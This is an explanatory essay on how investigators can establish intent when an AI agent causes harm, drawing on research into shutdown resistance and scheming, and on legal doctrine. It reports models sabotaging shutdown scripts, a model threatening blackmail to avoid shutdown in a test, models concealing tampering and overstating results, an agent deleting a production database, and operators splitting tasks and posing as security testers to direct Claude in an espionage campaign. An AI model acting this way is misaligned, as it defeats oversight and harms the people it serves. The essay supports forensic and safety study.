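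An investigator can use the probability that the agent should have assigned, rather than the agent's own estimate. If the agent assumed that a backup existed and put the chance of permanent loss at 10%, its degree of blameworthiness by its own estimate is only 0.08. But if the system's documentation stated that backups were switched off, the investigator could use the higher probability that this implies. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner do the same for a doctor who prescribes a drug without reading the warnings.

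### Turning the definitions into tests

Investigators can't look up a language model's utilities in its files. Ward and colleagues therefore also define intention by behaviour alone. If fixing an outcome in advance changes what the agent does, the outcome was among its reasons:

Γ(*M*) ≠ Γ(*M* with *Y* fixed)

where Γ(*M*) is the agent's behaviour in environment *M*. They prove that this agrees with their main definition for an agent that always finds the best policy after any change and switches policies only for a strict gain. Real models come close to this at best.

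Ward and colleagues give the example of a program trained to collect a coin at the end of each level of a video game. When researchers placed the coin directly in front of it, the program still ran to the end of the level, so collecting the coin had not been its reason for running there. In another example, Ward and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". GPT-4 stopped steering the conversation once the user had said the word, but continued when the user said "apple".

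A third example shows how the test can fail. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied mechanically, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. But the added sentence also named the explosive, which may have revealed what the text was about or led GPT-4 to give harmlessness more weight relative to helpfulness. When investigators reword a prompt to change an action's expected benefit, they have to check that the new wording hasn't changed something else.

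For the deleted database, the investigators could rebuild the agent's situation and make one change at a time. The third agent in this table deleted the database because it mistook it for a test copy that it was supposed to remove:

| Change | Disk-space agent | Hiding agent | Mistaken agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarge the disk | Stops deleting | Still deletes | Still deletes |
| Tell it that the engineers already know about the error | Still deletes | Stops deleting | Still deletes |
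| State that the database is live and that nobody may delete it | May stop | May stop | Stops deleting |
| Offer an equally large cache that it may clear | Clears the cache | Still deletes | Still deletes |

These predictions are for simple cases, and a real agent may have several reasons at once. The clear instruction is the least informative of the four changes, because an agent with a purpose of its own may also obey. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) gives the example of a dog that drops something disgusting when its owner asks, even though it would still rather eat it. Likewise, an agent that stops after a clear instruction may have had a purpose that the instruction outweighed.

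The original transcript can also contain signs of intention. Concealment is strongest as evidence when it took extra steps, such as editing a log that the task gave the agent no reason to touch. A false final report is weaker evidence, because models also misreport by mistake. Investigators can test whether the prospect of detection affects the agent's choice by checking whether it deletes less often when told that people will review its actions.

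Retrying a blocked action does not by itself show intent, because agents routinely retry failed commands. It is stronger evidence if the error message showed that a policy forbade the deletion and the agent then changed its own permissions. An agent that acknowledged the prohibition beforehand knew the rule, but it may still have misunderstood which of two instructions took priority. The best-known dispute about the motives of AI agents centers on that possibility.

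### Why did models resist shutdown?

*Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, July 2025) reports experiments by Palisade Research in which each model worked through simple maths problems on a computer it controlled by typed commands. Partway through, the model received a notice that the computer would shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs.

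When the researchers then added the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down", three OpenAI models still sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in some runs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied once they had this instruction. Grok 3, Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus never resisted, even without it.

Critics replied that the models had conflicting instructions, since a model that shut down couldn't finish the problems. Palisade tried four clearer prompts. These reduced resistance, but codex-mini still prevented shutdown in 47% of runs when told to allow it "even if you have not completed the task". Moving the instruction to the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions, increased sabotage, even though OpenAI had trained its models to prioritize developers' instructions over users'.

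Palisade also looked for a survival motive. Resistance to shutdown rose substantially in every model tested when the prompt warned that the computer held the only copy of the model, which would "never run again". The researchers thought the models had probably recognised this scenario as fiction. A reader of the post later rewrote the task to give points for answers until a shutdown notice arrived, and after that only for shutting down. In 100 runs each, o3 and o4-mini never avoided shutdown and codex-mini did so once. With a similar warning added, o4-mini avoided it twice and the other two never did.

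Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, a 2025 reanalysis by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, approached the question by reading Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning. In their version, the model repeatedly ran a command to get its next problem. The third time, a notice said that running the command again would shut the computer down. They counted the model as compliant only if it ran the command immediately:

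| Condition | Gemini 2.5 Pro complied (1,000 runs each) |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Shutdown takes precedence, and the model should keep running the command | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

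In the other 93% of runs, Gemini most often tried to submit its answers early, save its results or read the script, none of which Palisade would have counted as sabotage. The clarified instructions also eliminated resistance in 500 runs with o3 and o4-mini. Google DeepMind concluded that ambiguous instructions explained the behaviour better than a survival drive, though it didn't rule out a mild preference for self-preservation. Even with no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.3%.

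The clarified prompt set the order of priority and also explained how to comply. It included the explanation because Gemini had sometimes stopped issuing commands altogether, treating this as the way to accept the shutdown. Palisade's clearer prompts worked less well when Google DeepMind ran them in its own environment. The difference may therefore come partly from explaining how to comply, not only from setting the priority.

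A small replication supports both sides' observations. In BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, a participant in a one-week project ran o4-mini 100 times with each set of prompts. The model resisted shutdown in about 15% of runs under Palisade's prompt (95% confidence interval 8% to 22%), compared with 23.4% in Palisade's own 1,000 runs. It never resisted under prompts modelled on Google DeepMind's.

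Palisade's later study covered thirteen models. According to Thorstad, the three most capable (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs when they had no instruction to allow it. A request to comply in the user's prompt cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when the prompt put shutdown before the task, and in 2% when the prompt gave shutdown priority over literally any other instruction.

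Thorstad offers four reasons to give these results little weight. The models caused no significant harm, the study used only one task, most of the resistance that continued despite instructions came from one model, and Google DeepMind's clearer wording eliminated the behaviour in the models it tested. He is assessing arguments that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, and one model's behaviour is weak evidence for them. An investigator is asking a narrower question, about one particular model. If one model ignores an instruction in 72% of runs and another in none, the investigator needs to test the model that deleted the database rather than rely on averages across language models.

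Palisade's researchers replied to the reanalysis that they had never claimed a general survival motive, and that they too attributed much of the behaviour to a drive to finish the task. They added that some models still resisted shutdown even when told that it took priority. They also said they had found the behaviour on roughly their second attempt, not after a long search for prompts that would produce it.

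The two sides therefore agree about the likely motive more than their titles suggest. The same run can involve both "ambiguous instructions" and "intentional sabotage." Ward and colleagues consider a robot that resists being switched off because it has to fetch coffee, and they count the resistance as intended because it is a means to the coffee. In the same way, a model that disables a script to finish its maths problems intends to disable the script. The ambiguity explains why it put the problems first. The last row of the table reports the most direct test of motive. Once Gemini had submitted its answers, shutdown no longer threatened the task, and the resistance disappeared, whereas a model that valued survival for its own sake should still have resisted.

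People still disagree about how reassuring this is. A reader commenting on Google DeepMind's post argued that a model which prevents shutdown to complete its current task is already following the logic that worries safety researchers, since almost any task is easier to finish while running. A co-author replied that a goal taken from the user's instructions is much easier to control than one the model carries across situations. In the database case, investigators should therefore test whether the deletion also occurs in unrelated tasks, because if it does, better instructions for one task won't be enough.

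### The lesson from talking apes

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) warns that researchers are reading motives into AI systems much as an earlier generation read language into apes. In the 1960s and 1970s, several teams taught sign language to chimpanzees and a gorilla. One chimpanzee, Washoe, signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. The excitement faded after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. He found that the trainers had unconsciously prompted the signs. Nim's longest "sentence", of 16 signs, consisted of repeated requests for an orange.

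Summerfield and colleagues identify four failings in research on ape language: hype, weak safeguards against the researchers' own bias, reliance on anecdotes without controls, and no clear theory of what would count as language. They see similar problems in studies of scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its makers don't want. In one experiment they describe, the model was prompted to achieve its goal "at all costs" and told that nothing else mattered. A model that then disables an oversight mechanism may be following that instruction. Summerfield and colleagues ask for control conditions, explicit hypotheses and less use of words that attribute a mind to the model, but they don't dismiss the risk of scheming.

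An investigator starts with a single incident, whereas a researcher can collect more runs before claiming anything. A transcript in which an agent writes about covering its tracks is vivid, but it is still one anecdote, so the controls have to come from re-runs.

Other researchers at Summerfield and colleagues' institution, the UK AI Security Institute, responded to this challenge in *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026). They registered their plan in advance and collected more than 600,000 runs from 23 models in 11 simulated workplaces. In one, an assistant that sorts a chief executive's messages could suppress a recommendation to discontinue it. The researchers varied 12 features independently. Six were strategic features, which should matter to an agent pursuing a goal, such as a conflict with its operators' aims or a threat to replace it. The other six were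 non-strategic, such as the date, irrelevant filler text or an instruction to consult people when unsure.

They measured how much each feature changed the odds of unsanctioned behaviour, instead of how often the behaviour occurred:

log odds = *b* + *c*₁(*F*₁) + … + *c*₁₂(*F*₁₂)

where *F*₁ to *F*₁₂ are the features, each *c* is the fitted effect of one of them, and *b* is a baseline for the model and environment. The focus on changes helps to separate explanations. A model might rarely interfere with a shutdown because it has little drive to preserve itself, or because it seldom interferes with anything that people have set up. The raw rate can't distinguish these, but comparing runs in which interference would save the model with runs in which it wouldn't can do so.

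Strategic and non-strategic features explained about equal amounts of the behaviour. A stated goal and a conflict with the operators' aims each raised the odds of the behaviour by roughly half. More capable models seemed more sensitive to such a conflict, although individual models varied widely. *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary of the study, reports that the strategic share ranges from about 30% to 70% across models and concludes that earlier one-off cases partly reflect genuine misalignment in those situations. That is a fair answer to the suspicion that all such cases are artefacts, but the equal split depends on which 12 features the researchers chose. The summary also acknowledges that a goal conflict might lead models to delete more messages only because it makes the opportunity more noticeable.

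Järviniemi and colleagues also describe a mistake that investigators could easily make. Unsanctioned behaviour was so rare in their first environments that they had to change the environments to produce any. If a researcher keeps adjusting a scenario until the model misbehaves and then removes the supposed motive, the misbehaviour will probably decline even if the motive had no effect, because the original result was partly luck.

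Suppose the investigators can't reproduce the deletion at first, so they try 30 wordings of the task and run each one ten times. If the agent's true deletion rate is 10% under every wording, the chance that at least one wording produces three or more deletions is about 89%. If they pick that wording and run it again with a larger disk, they will probably see about one deletion in ten and mistakenly conclude that the agent had wanted disk space. To avoid this, they should collect fresh runs both with and without the larger disk. *How to design environments for understanding model motives* (2026) adds that conflicting directives and nudges in a test can also produce behaviour that looks like a motive.

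### Can investigators trust the reasoning trace?

The agent's reasoning trace may include its reason for deleting the database. Gruber and Hilgert describe such traces as forensic evidence with no counterpart in traditional software. A trace is useful as evidence of motive only if it is faithful, meaning that it includes the considerations that actually determined the action.

Summerfield and colleagues describe work in which researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions to test whether models' written reasoning revealed what influenced their answers. Models often switched to the hinted answer, but their reasoning mentioned relying on the hint in only 20% to 30% of cases. If the same rate applied to an agent that wanted to hide an error, its trace would omit that wish 70% to 80% of the time. An agent without the wish would presumably never mention it. A trace that doesn't mention the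 wish would then be only about 1.3 times as probable from an innocent agent as from a guilty one, which is almost no evidence of innocence. The rate for agents carrying out long tasks could be quite different.

A stated motive is better than none, but it may not be the one that mattered most. In *Why did my model do that*, Aditya and Gerson asked the model Kimi K2.5 to improve a company's funding email. The company's files showed that its main client used the product to monitor an ethnic minority. In 65% of runs, the model added a warning to the investors. When it had to justify its changes, it cited protecting investors in every such run, legal compliance in 97% and ethics in 84%. Yet ethics, cited least often of the three, had the most influence. Removing the ethically troubling content cut the warnings to 35%, about three times the effect of any other single change.

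They also found that one motive can mask another. Moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden made little difference at first, but after they removed several other reasons for a warning, the same change cut the rate from 19% to 3%. An investigator who tests one motive at a time could therefore dismiss a real one, just as testing one input at a time can wrongly rule out two inputs that were both responsible.

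The text of the reasoning can still affect what a model does. In another test, DeepSeek R1 found a note in which an earlier instance of itself admitted tampering with an evaluation. When asked whether it had noticed anything suspicious, R1 concealed the tampering in 46.9% of runs, compared with 7.4% when the note came from a whistleblowing employee instead. R1's reasoning often mentioned consistency with the earlier instance, so the researchers repeatedly regenerated any sentence about the earlier instance's identity. Concealment fell to 33.0%, so those sentences were evidently part of the cause, but not all of it.

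It is therefore better to read the trace first and then test what it suggests than to accept or ignore it. Google DeepMind followed this order with the shutdown experiments, and *Model Incrimination* (2026) recommends it as a general protocol. Since nobody knows a model's true motive, the paper relies on agreement among independent experiments. It concludes that Kimi K2 Thinking took shortcuts because of a real disposition towards less effort. But it couldn't establish whether the model believed it was acting against the user's wishes, because the test results had other possible explanations. An investigation of a deleted database might well explain the agent's purpose without establishing whether it knew the deletion was forbidden.

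Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, which affects both the trace and the re-runs. In Google DeepMind's experiment, Gemini's reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle in 33% of non-compliant runs. It did so in 89% of the smaller number of runs where Gemini resisted despite an advance instruction. A model that interprets a shutdown notice as an obstacle in a game may intend to get around it without intending to defy anyone.

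A model can also behave better when it recognises a test. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude 4, a report on its tests of the model, describes an experiment with invented company emails. As Thorstad recounts, the emails revealed that a supervisor planned to shut the model down and was having an affair, and the model threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Schlatter and colleagues cite related work by Anthropic in which models showed more self-preservation when they stated in their reasoning that the situation was real. Harmless behaviour in an obvious test may therefore be weak evidence of how a model will behave in a live system.

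Aditya and Gerson distinguish a model that notices an artificial setting from one that works out what the test measures and adjusts its behaviour. Kimi K2.5 behaved almost identically whether or not it remarked on being tested, which suggests that it only noticed the setting. Investigators who re-run the deletion can also compare the agent's behaviour when it mentions a test and when it doesn't, but this will miss an agent that recognises the test without mentioning it. Summerfield and colleagues also cite work suggesting that models learn to leave their intentions out of their reasoning when developers monitor it for cheating.

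### Asking the agent afterwards

When investigators ask an agent why it deleted a database, the model generates a new answer from the transcript and the question. It generally has no record of its earlier computation apart from the transcript, so its explanation may be no better informed than an outsider's.

Schlatter and colleagues asked models to repeat their instructions, describe what they had done and say whether they had complied. Many admitted the sabotage and said they had needed to finish the task. One said it had followed "the developer instructions to override shutdown", although it had been instructed to do the opposite. Such an answer doesn't show whether the model was deceiving anyone or had produced a plausible story.

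How an investigator asks the question can reverse the answer. According to a reader's comment on *Why did my model do that*, Kimi K2 Thinking read a file containing a secret number that it was supposed to work out. When researchers continued the same session and asked whether this had been legitimate, it said yes 80% of the time. When they showed it the complete session as somebody else's, it never said yes. An investigator who asked only one of these questions would record either an honest misunderstanding or an admission, depending on which one they chose.

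An agent giving the same answer repeatedly is only weak evidence that the answer reflects its motives. After each of 70 runs in which Kimi K2.5 had warned investors, Aditya and Gerson asked it whether it had acted to protect the recipient, to hold the company accountable, or for other reasons. It chose protection all 70 times, even though their experiments had shown that several motives contributed. When they asked it to rank its motives, it most often put human rights first, which matched the experiments. But they knew the ranking was more accurate only because they had already run those experiments.

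Investigators can still interview the agent for leads. If it says it believed a backup existed, they can look in the transcript for a file or tool result that supported this belief, then re-run the task with that information corrected. If it says it needed disk space, they can re-run the task with a larger disk.

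## Did the user or employee mean it, and can "the AI did it" be tested?

The same definition of intention applies to employees and agents. In the sales example, the employee intended the leak if they sent the request because they expected the customer records to go out, and wouldn't have sent it otherwise. Investigators can run an agent a hundred times with one input changed, but they can't rerun an employee's decision, so the evidence has to come from what the employee typed, approved, changed and hid around that time.

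### Signs of a person's purpose

The questions a user types into an AI tool can be evidence of intent. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2026), a government contractor fired the brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter at about 4:50 p.m. on 18 February 2025, but Muneeb's network connection still worked. The indictment alleges that he deleted the first government database at 4:56 and had deleted about 96 by 5:52. At 4:59 he allegedly asked an AI tool how to clear system logs after deleting databases, and at 5:44 he allegedly asked how to clear the event logs of a Windows server. Three days later, a co-conspirator allegedly wiped both brothers' company laptops.

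The AI tool in this case only answered questions, but an agent's transcript would contain the same kind of evidence. An innocent explanation is hard to sustain because the first question came a minute after the alleged deletion of a Homeland Security database, from someone who no longer had a job there. Without that context, either question could be innocent, since administrators clear logs for ordinary reasons. A jury convicted Sohaib of conspiracy to commit computer fraud and two other offences in May 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man*. The indictment attributes the AI questions to Muneeb, so Sohaib's conviction doesn't show how much they mattered as evidence.

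Most signs of intent have an innocent reading that investigators can check. These examples are invented variations on the sales case:

| Sign | Innocent reading | What could separate them |
|---|---|---|
| The request names "all customer records" | A contract entitles the partner to them | The contract and earlier deliveries |
| The employee first asked whether anyone monitors large exports | They wanted to avoid a false alarm | Whether they told the security team |
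| They clicked "allow" before the email went out | They clicked by habit | What the screen displayed, and whether they ever refused a request |
| They had removed the rule "never send customer names" | The rule kept blocking ordinary work | Failed tasks from the days before |
| The same export had failed twice that week | A legitimate report wasn't working | Whether they asked for help or looked for a way around the block |
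| They deleted the session | They tidy up regularly, or feared blame | Whether they delete other sessions, and whether they knew of the alert |
| They were about to join the partner's company | Most people who change jobs take nothing | Messages with the partner about customer data |
| The partner later won some of those customers | The partner used records that arrived by mistake | Payments or promises made before the export |

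Motive and benefit are the easiest signs to read too much into. Even if the assistant had sent the records unasked, the employee would still have been about to change jobs, and the partner would still have gained. Edits to the agent's instructions are usually better evidence because they come before the harm and someone had to make them. But the investigator still has to confirm that the employee made the edit and that it mattered. Re-running the agent with the old rule restored can show whether the rule would have stopped the export.

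### What a vague request can hide

An honest employee or a thief could tell an AI assistant to "send the partner the figures they need." A thief who expects the assistant to share too much can let it choose what to send and later truthfully say they never asked for customer records.

Re-runs can show what a request's wording was likely to produce. Suppose the assistant answers this request with the full table in 12 of 20 runs when there is no planted instruction in the inbox. If the employee had used the same wording in March and opened the resulting file, they had good reason to expect the same result. If the employee had never used that wording before, the 12 runs show only what someone who had tested the assistant could have predicted.

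Earlier drafts of the request can also help show what the employee meant. An employee who is refused the full table might try again with vaguer wording. People often reword requests after a mistaken refusal, so the change itself proves little. It is more suspicious if the employee removes only the words that caused the refusal and keeps pursuing the same result. The employee's reaction matters too, but only if they saw what the assistant had sent. Someone who wanted a sales total would probably have objected to 4,000 customer records.

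An employee may also deliberately avoid finding out what an agent is doing. The law firm Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) points to wilful blindness, a doctrine under which US courts can treat a person as knowing a fact if they consciously avoided confirming it. An employee who switched off approval requests for every task was probably tired of them, but switching them off only for exports to one partner would be harder to explain innocently.

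### When the user deceives the agent

A user can give an agent clear instructions and still hide their purpose. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. Its operators told Claude they worked for cybersecurity firms and were running defensive tests. They also split the operation into small tasks that each looked legitimate.

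Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, but that share doesn't show whose purpose the work served. People chose the targets and approved the move from scouting to active intrusion, the use of stolen credentials and the final selection of data to take. In one example, Claude worked on a database for two to six hours, and an operator then spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the findings and approving what to take. That approval is better evidence of intent than Claude's share of the work, because the operator knew what the agent had found and chose to continue.

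A genuine security tester would also approve such steps, but a genuine test has a defined scope and a client who agreed to it. Evidence of these lies outside the transcript, so an investigator can ask the target whether it had agreed to any test. The investigator also needs to review all the sessions linked to an account together, because a single session may contain only a routine-looking check.

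Investigators also need to confirm the agent's claims of success. Anthropic found that Claude often overstated its results, for example by reporting credentials that didn't work. A transcript could therefore describe a theft that didn't happen.

Anthropic's report omits the prompts and the evidence that linked the accounts to the Chinese state, and the company had a commercial interest in showing that users had tricked its model. But if the report's description of repeated human approvals is accurate, the agent must have been acting at its users' request.

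Investigators can test whether a false statement to an AI assistant contributed to a leak. Suppose an employee told the assistant that the legal department had approved an export, although it had not. If the assistant refuses the same request without that statement, the statement helped cause the leak. The employee may still have believed it, perhaps because a colleague said so, so the investigator has to find out where the claim came from.

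### When a person's edit looks like the model's choice

On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) gives the example of a baseball podcast that had asked about a player's statistics. Users could see only the replies, which looked like the result of a fault or fixation that came from the model itself.

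xAI blamed a person. In a statement quoted in Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says Unauthorized Modification Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy*, it said that an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt, its standing instructions, had directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that the change had bypassed the company's review process and that xAI had reversed it. Grok's own answer was misleading. Asked about the replies, it denied that anyone had programmed it to promote such ideas, according to eWeek.

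xAI's account is plausible as an explanation of the replies, which lasted only a few hours. It leaves the editor's intent much less clear. Bypassing a review suggests that the editor expected reviewers to reject the change, although someone in a hurry might also skip the review. And a person who wanted Grok to answer questions about South Africa in a certain way may not have wanted it to raise the subject with baseball fans. The edit could have been deliberate and its most visible effect a mistake.

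To find out, investigators would need the exact text of the edit, any tests the editor ran beforehand and the editor's messages to colleagues. They would also need to match the edit to a login and confirm when it was made. xAI gave the time as about 3:15 a.m. PST, but California was on daylight time in May, so the local time could have been 3:15 or 4:15.

xAI didn't say what had happened to the staff involved, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. It had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February, as The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes. A company may prefer to blame a rule-breaking employee than its own weak controls. If the same thing happened twice within months, the controls were probably part of the cause as well. xAI has since published Grok's prompts,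 which lets outsiders check the current instructions for themselves.

### The Trojan horse defence

Defendants blamed software for their actions long before AI agents existed. In the Trojan horse defence, a defendant attributes the offence to a Trojan horse, a program that appears useful but hides a harmful function. *The Trojan Horse Defense in Cybercrime Cases* (Brenner, Carrier and Henninger, 2004) examines four early examples.

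The best known case is the 2003 London trial of Aaron Caffrey, 19, over an attack that froze the web server of the port of Houston. Both sides agreed that the attack came from his computer. The prosecution's examiner found the attack program, logs of its use and chat messages in which Caffrey apparently discussed it, but no Trojan. Caffrey said that intruders had used a Trojan that could erase itself. He called no independent computer expert to support this, but the jury acquitted him.

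In two other British cases, expert evidence supported the defence. An expert working for Julian Green, whom police had accused of possessing indecent images of children, found 11 Trojans on his computer. The prosecution offered no evidence against him, partly because it couldn't rule out that other people had access to the machine. Prosecutors also dropped similar charges against Karl Schofield after an expert concluded that a Trojan was responsible.

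The fourth defendant, an Alabama accountant named Eugene Pitts, blamed a virus for under-reporting his income by more than $630,000 over three years. A jury acquitted him too, although the supposed virus hadn't affected any of the returns he prepared for clients. His case suggests checking any claim of faulty software by looking at whether the fault also occurred where the accused had nothing to gain.

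Brenner and colleagues separate two uses of the defence. A defendant can deny the act, as Caffrey did, or admit the act and deny the intent. An accountant could admit filing a false return but say that malware had changed the figures without his knowledge. A person can also intend an attack without intending all the damage it causes. The prosecution itself argued that Caffrey was targeting a chat-room user who had insulted Americans, not the port.

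Before these cases, examiners had mostly looked for incriminating files and paid less attention to how the files had arrived. Brenner and colleagues recommend that they check:

- who could physically use the computer, and which programs accepted connections from outside
- which programs started automatically
- what any malware could do, when it arrived and whether it ever ran
- whether logs had gaps, or someone had tampered with file times
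- whether traces remained of a wiping tool, which overwrites files so that nobody can recover them

A wiping tool can't wipe itself, so an examiner may still find traces of it. But people also use these tools to protect private or company data, so finding those traces doesn't show that a Trojan existed or that the user was hiding a crime.

The timing of the checks also matters, because if examiners find malware only on a second search, the defence can argue that the owner could hardly have noticed what an expert had missed. Brenner and colleagues also suggest asking a suspect early on who else uses the computer and whether it has ever had a Trojan. An employee's first account of what they asked an agent to do is similarly valuable, especially if they give it before seeing the transcript.

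Brenner and colleagues thought the defence might become less effective as the public learned more about computers. Richard, Case and colleagues (2020), in *Trojan Defense Revisited*, still called it common, but it never reliably led to acquittals in criminal cases. It was much more successful in civil courts. Steel, in *Technical Soddi Defenses*, found that it had effectively shut down large copyright suits against unnamed internet users. An internet address, like a shared login, doesn't identify the person who used it.

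### Which checks carry over to agents

Some of the old checks work almost unchanged, while others lose most of their value:

| Check in a malware case | Use in an AI agent case |
|---|---|
| Who else had access? | Still useful, but must include anyone who can put text in front of the agent |
| Was the program running at the time? | Still useful, and a transcript may also show what it was doing |
| Did the fault occur where the suspect had nothing to gain? | Still useful, for example by checking exports to other partners |
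| Did anyone delete or stage evidence? | Still useful, and the model provider may hold another copy |
| Does antivirus software find anything? | Little use against a planted instruction, which is ordinary text |
| Is the suspected program present? | Little use, because the company installed the agent itself |
| Could the program have done this? | Little use if the agent has broad access, since it could do almost anything |
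| Does the suspect have the technical skill? | Weaker, because one plain sentence can order the whole task |

The check on skill has changed the most. In malware cases, prosecutors argued that a defendant was too skilled to be fooled by a Trojan, while defendants cited their own lack of skill. The Akhter indictment alleges that the brothers used an AI tool when they didn't know the database commands they needed. An employee's lack of technical skill is therefore much weaker evidence of innocence now.

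Checking what a program could do is also less useful for AI agents than for Trojans. Analysts can take a Trojan apart to see whether it could have downloaded a file. An AI sales assistant with access to the customer table can obviously export it, so it is more useful to measure how often the assistant does so after an innocent request.

Brenner and colleagues describe how a person can leave a computer unsecured on purpose so that they can later blame an intruder. Someone planning a theft could likewise give an agent excessive permissions and turn off its approval requests. Many honest people choose the same settings for convenience, so the investigator should check when the employee changed the settings and whether the change covered all tasks.

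### Testing the claim that "the AI did it"

"The AI did it" can mean several things, and each version predicts different evidence:

| The employee's claim | Evidence to expect if it is true | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| "I never asked for anything" | A schedule, another agent or someone else's message started the run | A request from the employee's account while they were typing at that computer |
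| "I asked for something else" | Repeating the request sometimes produces the full export | The employee approved a screen that listed 4,000 customer records |
| "Somebody tricked the agent" | A planted instruction, without which exports become rare | A complete record of the agent's input that contains no such instruction |
| "The agent deleted the transcript" | A tool call or process record of the deletion | A deletion command typed by the employee when the agent wasn't running |

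A low rate in the re-runs is only weak evidence against the second claim. If a company's employees make 10,000 requests a month, a mistake that occurs once in 1,000 runs will happen about ten times a month. Investigators see those ten runs and almost none of the 9,990 that went well. Even if the employee's account was true, repeating the request 20 times would probably not reproduce the mistake.

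Companies often lack the records to test any version of events. Stojan (2026), in *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?*, cites a survey of 300 business leaders by the security company Arkose Labs, in which only 26% were very confident that they could prove an agent had caused an incident. Stojan also cites a research note compiling vendor-sponsored surveys, which found that 68% of organisations can't reliably tell agent activity from human activity in their logs. Vendors have a reason to stress such gaps, but if a company does lack these records, an employee's failure to prove that the agent was responsible isn't evidence of guilt.

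In April 2026, Jer Crane, founder of the car rental software company PocketOS, said a coding agent had deleted the company's production database and backups with a single call to its cloud provider, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The headline quotes the agent's confession, but any explanation a model gives after the fact is weak evidence.

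Crane had an obvious reason not to want the data deleted, so he probably didn't order it. But the agent wasn't necessarily the only cause. Crane also blamed "systemic failures" in AI infrastructure, according to eDiscovery Today's *Claude AI Agent Deletes* (2026). A single call destroyed both the data and the backups, and a person with the same access could presumably have made it by mistake.

### What the law asks about intent

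The main US computer-crime statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires proof of a mental state. Its main offences include intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information, and intentionally causing damage by knowingly transmitting code (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, *AI Gone Rogue*, 2026). According to *AI Gone Rogue*, no court had decided by August 2026 how to measure intent when an AI system causes an intrusion.

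Alston & Bird expects the result to depend on the user's instructions. If the user told an agent to break in, the agent is a tool and the intent is the user's. If the instructions were vague, a court may ask whether the intrusion was foreseeable enough to count as the user's knowing act. If nobody could reasonably have expected the intrusion, criminal intent would be hard to prove. Evidence that the operator had ignored warnings, disabled safety controls or knowingly granted excessive permissions could make it easier to prove.

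One provision covers recklessness, the conscious disregard of a known risk. Cohen and colleagues argue that it might apply to a company that disables an agent's safeguards and leaves it connected to outside networks. But the provision they quote covers a person who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation and then recklessly causes damage. A prosecutor would therefore have to explain how a company that merely failed to contain its agent had intended the access.

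They also cite *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which an appeals court upheld the conviction of a man whose program had copied itself across a network without further direction from him. His lack of step-by-step control was therefore no defence. But he had released a program made to spread to other computers, whereas an employee who asks an assistant for sales figures has not chosen to do anything like that.

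Civil courts can find a company responsible without tracing each action to a person's order. In a case Alston & Bird describe, Amazon sued Perplexity over an AI browser that entered customers' Amazon accounts with their permission. The court granted a preliminary injunction, focusing largely on the allegation that the access continued after Amazon revoked its authorisation. The injunction was on hold pending appeal when Alston & Bird wrote in July 2026.

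California has limited the "the AI did it" defense in civil cases. Under AB 316, now section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue in its defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. The governor signed the bill in October 2025 (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, 2025), and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

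Defendants can still present evidence about causation and foreseeability, so the law doesn't make every user of AI liable. If customers in the sales example sued the company in California, it couldn't escape liability simply by showing that its assistant had acted unasked, but it could argue that a stranger's planted instruction had caused the leak or that nobody could have foreseen it. The investigation would therefore matter as much as before. AB 316 also applies only to civil actions, so it doesn't prevent an employee from arguing in a criminal trial that the AI acted on its own.

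Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue more broadly in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that AI should be judged by objective standards, which compare conduct with what a reasonable person would do. They worry that if liability depends on intention and AI programs have none in the human sense, people could avoid liability by using them. They propose that the law presume an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. The people and companies that design and use these programs would have to take reasonable care to reduce the risks.

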